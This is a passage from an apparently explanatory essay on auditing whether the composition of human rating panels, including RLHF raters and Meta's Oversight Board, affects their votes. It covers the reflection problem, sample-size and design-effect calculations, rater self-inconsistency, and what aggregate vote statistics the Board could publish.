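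Random assignment also doesn't show which of a colleague's traits influence the other members. *Peers as treatments* (Krauth, 2025) interprets coefficients like τ as the effect of replacing a typical person of one type with a typical person of another. If the cautious members also tend to be engineers, τ includes whatever influence engineers have. The estimate is good enough for deciding whether to recruit more people like the present cautious members, but it doesn't show that cautious lawyers would have the same effect.

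Predictions about mixes nobody has tried are even riskier. Krauth describes an experiment in which Scott Carrell and colleagues used results from earlier students to design groups for a later class that were supposed to be optimal. The new groups performed poorly because the original data included no mixes like theirs. An organizer who has tested panels with one or two permissive members should run a pilot before using panels with four.

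### Why regressing votes on colleagues' votes misleads

If members vote "unsafe" more often when their colleagues do, that does not show that they influence one another, because they are judging the same items. Suppose raters who never meet judge equal numbers of clear violations, which each rater flags 90% of the time, and harmless items, which each flags 10% of the time. If one rater flags an item, it is a violation with probability 0.9, so a second rater flags it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the first rater passes the item, that probability is 0.18. Regressing one rater's vote on the other's would therefore give an apparent effect of 64 percentage points, even though neither rater influenced the other.

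The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell from the movements whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both. In the same way, panel members may vote alike because they influence one another or because they are similar people looking at the same item.

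In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) adds the possibility that people respond to their companions' characteristics rather than their behavior. For example, a student might drop out because classmates are dropping out, or because of the classmates' social backgrounds. He proved that a researcher who doesn't already know which group influences a person can't identify that group from data on behavior, or even establish that any influence exists.

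Using the colleagues' types avoids much of this trouble. A type recorded before the vote can't change in response to it, and a lottery keeps types unrelated to the item. However, τ doesn't show whether members responded to their colleagues' votes, arguments or mere presence.

An organizer who agrees with Fischman that colleagues' votes are what matters can estimate the effect of those votes from random panels by also assuming that colleagues influence a member only through their votes. When one member of a panel of three is replaced, the effect of one vote is then the shift in each remaining colleague's vote divided by the sum of that shift and the shift in the vote from the replaced member's seat. The assumption would fail if a member lost the vote but supplied a fact that changed the others' minds.

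Private first votes remove part of the reflection problem, because a first vote can't be a response to a colleague's final vote. They don't remove the effect of everyone judging the same item. A member may switch to "unsafe" after rereading a plainly dangerous answer, and colleagues who voted "unsafe" at the start will appear to have caused the switch. Sending the item to two panels helps, since both have the same chance to reread it.

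### How many cases the test needs

An audit can easily be too small to find anything. Suppose members vote "unsafe" 50% of the time on one kind of panel and 60% on the other. The organizer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power"), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula is:

votes per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

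In the formula, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the power. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.6, it gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 independent votes for each kind of panel.

Members of the same panel rarely vote independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) corrects for this with the Kish design effect, which multiplies the required number of votes by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of panel members and ρ is the correlation between their votes. The same factor reduced nine AI judges to about two votes. For five members whose votes have a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the audit needs about 845 votes, or 170 panels, per arm.

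| Rise to be detected | Independent votes per arm | Votes per arm if ρ = 0.3 | Panels of five per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 | 3,437 | 688 |
| 50% to 57% | 794 | 1,745 | 349 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 847 | 170 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 | 199 | 40 |

The effect in the second row is roughly the size of one colleague's effect on an appeals judge. The correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption, and the organizer should estimate it from a pilot. Discussion among panelists will usually raise the correlation. If every panel ends up unanimous, ρ is 1 and each panel counts as a single vote, so detecting a 10-point rise takes 385 panels per arm. An outsider who sees only verdicts also gets just one observation per panel.

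Giving both panels the same items greatly reduces the number of panel sittings the test needs. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 correlation exists because some items are plainly worse than others, and the rest arises within the panel. Comparing the two panels on the same item cancels out the first part, so the organizer needs only about 93 items, each judged once by each panel, for a total of 186 sittings instead of 340.

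Meta's Oversight Board has decided too few cases for anything but a coarse test. Outsiders can't run the test because panelists are anonymous, and the Board's own staff have only the 200 or so cases that Yoshino and Lemos counted by July 2026. With the 14-to-6 split used earlier, only about 26 of those panels would have had no minority member. At a correlation of 0.3, staff who had kept every vote could reliably detect a difference between those panels and the rest only if it was about 20 percentage points or more. If half the panels had included a minority member and half had not, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would still be about 13 points. Both thresholds exceed the 5-to-11-point difference that replacing one judge made on one-sided appeals panels, so a finding of "no significant effect" at the Board would be very weak evidence that composition doesn't matter.

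The cases that the full Board sends to a second panel are a poor substitute for an experiment, because the Board has already objected to the first panel's draft. The two panels would probably disagree whatever their make-up.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some apparent disagreement between groups comes from people who would not give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such people in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

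The researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By that standard, 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because some of its pairs described different degrees of harm and deserved different scores. Among the pairs that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

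Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave inconsistent scores to identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 cases the content, such as a greeting, gave people no basis for a stable preference, and that in another 14 raters could reasonably judge the answer in more than one way. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

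Random inconsistency in votes usually makes a composition effect look smaller and harder to detect. If a fifth of all votes were coin flips, a real 10-point difference would shrink to 8 points, and the audit would need about 270 panels per arm instead of 170 to detect it. In a small audit, though, one panel may get more of the erratic raters by chance, and the organizer may mistake the result for a difference between political camps.

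Inconsistency can also push ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. For comparison, the average gap between Black and White raters in DIVE was about 11% of the scale's length, though on very different material. Part of the PluriHarms gap may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so an organizer should compare the two before crediting the reversals to better data.

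Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of individual raters' inconsistency, so organizers can't screen it out by recruiting different kinds of people. They can measure it by repeating a small share of items, some word for word and some reworded, at least a few days apart. Repetition won't reveal that raters interpret a word differently if each rater is consistent. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the check, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To find these differences, organizers have to ask raters what they thought the word meant.

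### Shifts that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions may change what raters prefer. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might start to favor answers that comfort the user immediately. This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than from people who compare chatbot answers.

If the hypothesis is right, recruiting more raters under the same conditions won't correct the shift. Suppose 20% of votes come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall rate of choosing that answer rises by 3 points whether there are 100 raters or 10,000. Shared conditions can also make raters' votes more alike, and the resulting loss of precision (the design effect) is severe for large groups. If votes within a team have a correlation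 of 0.1, the votes of 1,000 raters in teams of 200 are about as informative as 48 independent votes.

The effect of working conditions can look like a composition effect if those conditions differ between groups. For example, a developer might recruit conservatives through one contractor and progressives through another that also assigns its staff to review violent content. The political gap in the ratings would then include any effect of the violent content. The developer can reduce this risk by mixing both groups within each contractor, shift and week.

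Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for votes that drift during a session or change for many raters at once. A new guideline or a new version of the chatbot can produce the same pattern, so the organizer needs a dated record of those changes. If votes are stable once the organizer accounts for those changes and the topics being rated, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

### Reading the warning signs

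| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The colleagues' mix predicts first votes | A faulty draw, or members who knew who would sit with them | Check the original draw; take first votes before naming the panel |
| Panels of the same make-up disagree as often as differently composed ones | Chance, or an effect too small for the sample | Test more items before changing recruitment |
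| Raters contradict themselves on repeated items | Items that give no basis for a preference, or vague criteria | Drop empty items; rewrite the question |
| Raters are consistent, but groups differ on one quality | Different readings of the same word, or different values | Ask raters to explain; split the quality into narrower questions |
| Many raters' votes change in the same week | A new guideline, a new model or shared strain | Compare only votes from the same period; rotate difficult material |
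| First votes differ by type, but discussion moves nobody | Headcount effect | Adjust recruitment, weights or seats |
| Lone members give up their first vote without citing a new fact | Pressure to agree | Keep the second vote private; add another minority seat |
| One-sided panels become more extreme after discussion | Group polarization | Mix the panel and balance the brief |

Asylum appeals give another reason not to be reassured by a lack of dissent. In *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges*, Fischman (2011) found that 95% of the decisions were unanimous, but estimated that about half the cases could have come out differently before another panel.

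### What a board could publish

The Oversight Board's bylaws require an annual report with the number and type of cases, a summary of decisions, and a breakdown of submissions by region, source and platform. They don't require the report to cover the make-up of panels or how members voted. The Board could publish more without naming panelists, but some details might still identify them. Readers can already narrow the regional seat on each panel to a few people. If the Board also disclosed that a panel's only minority member had dissented, readers might work out who it was.

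The Board could more safely publish totals covering several years, grouped by the number of minority members on the panel. For each group, it could give the number of panels, the share of first and final votes for removing the post, and the number of members who changed their votes in each direction. It should merge any group with fewer than about ten panels into another. It should also not update the totals after every case, because readers could subtract the old figures from the new ones and work out a single panel's votes.

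The full regression needs records of individual votes, which the Board's confidentiality rules would keep from the public. An outside auditor bound by the same rules could run the regression and publish the coefficients, their margins of error and the result of the check on the lottery. Before seeing any votes, the auditor should publish its plan, including which difference among members it will test and the smallest effect the test could detect.
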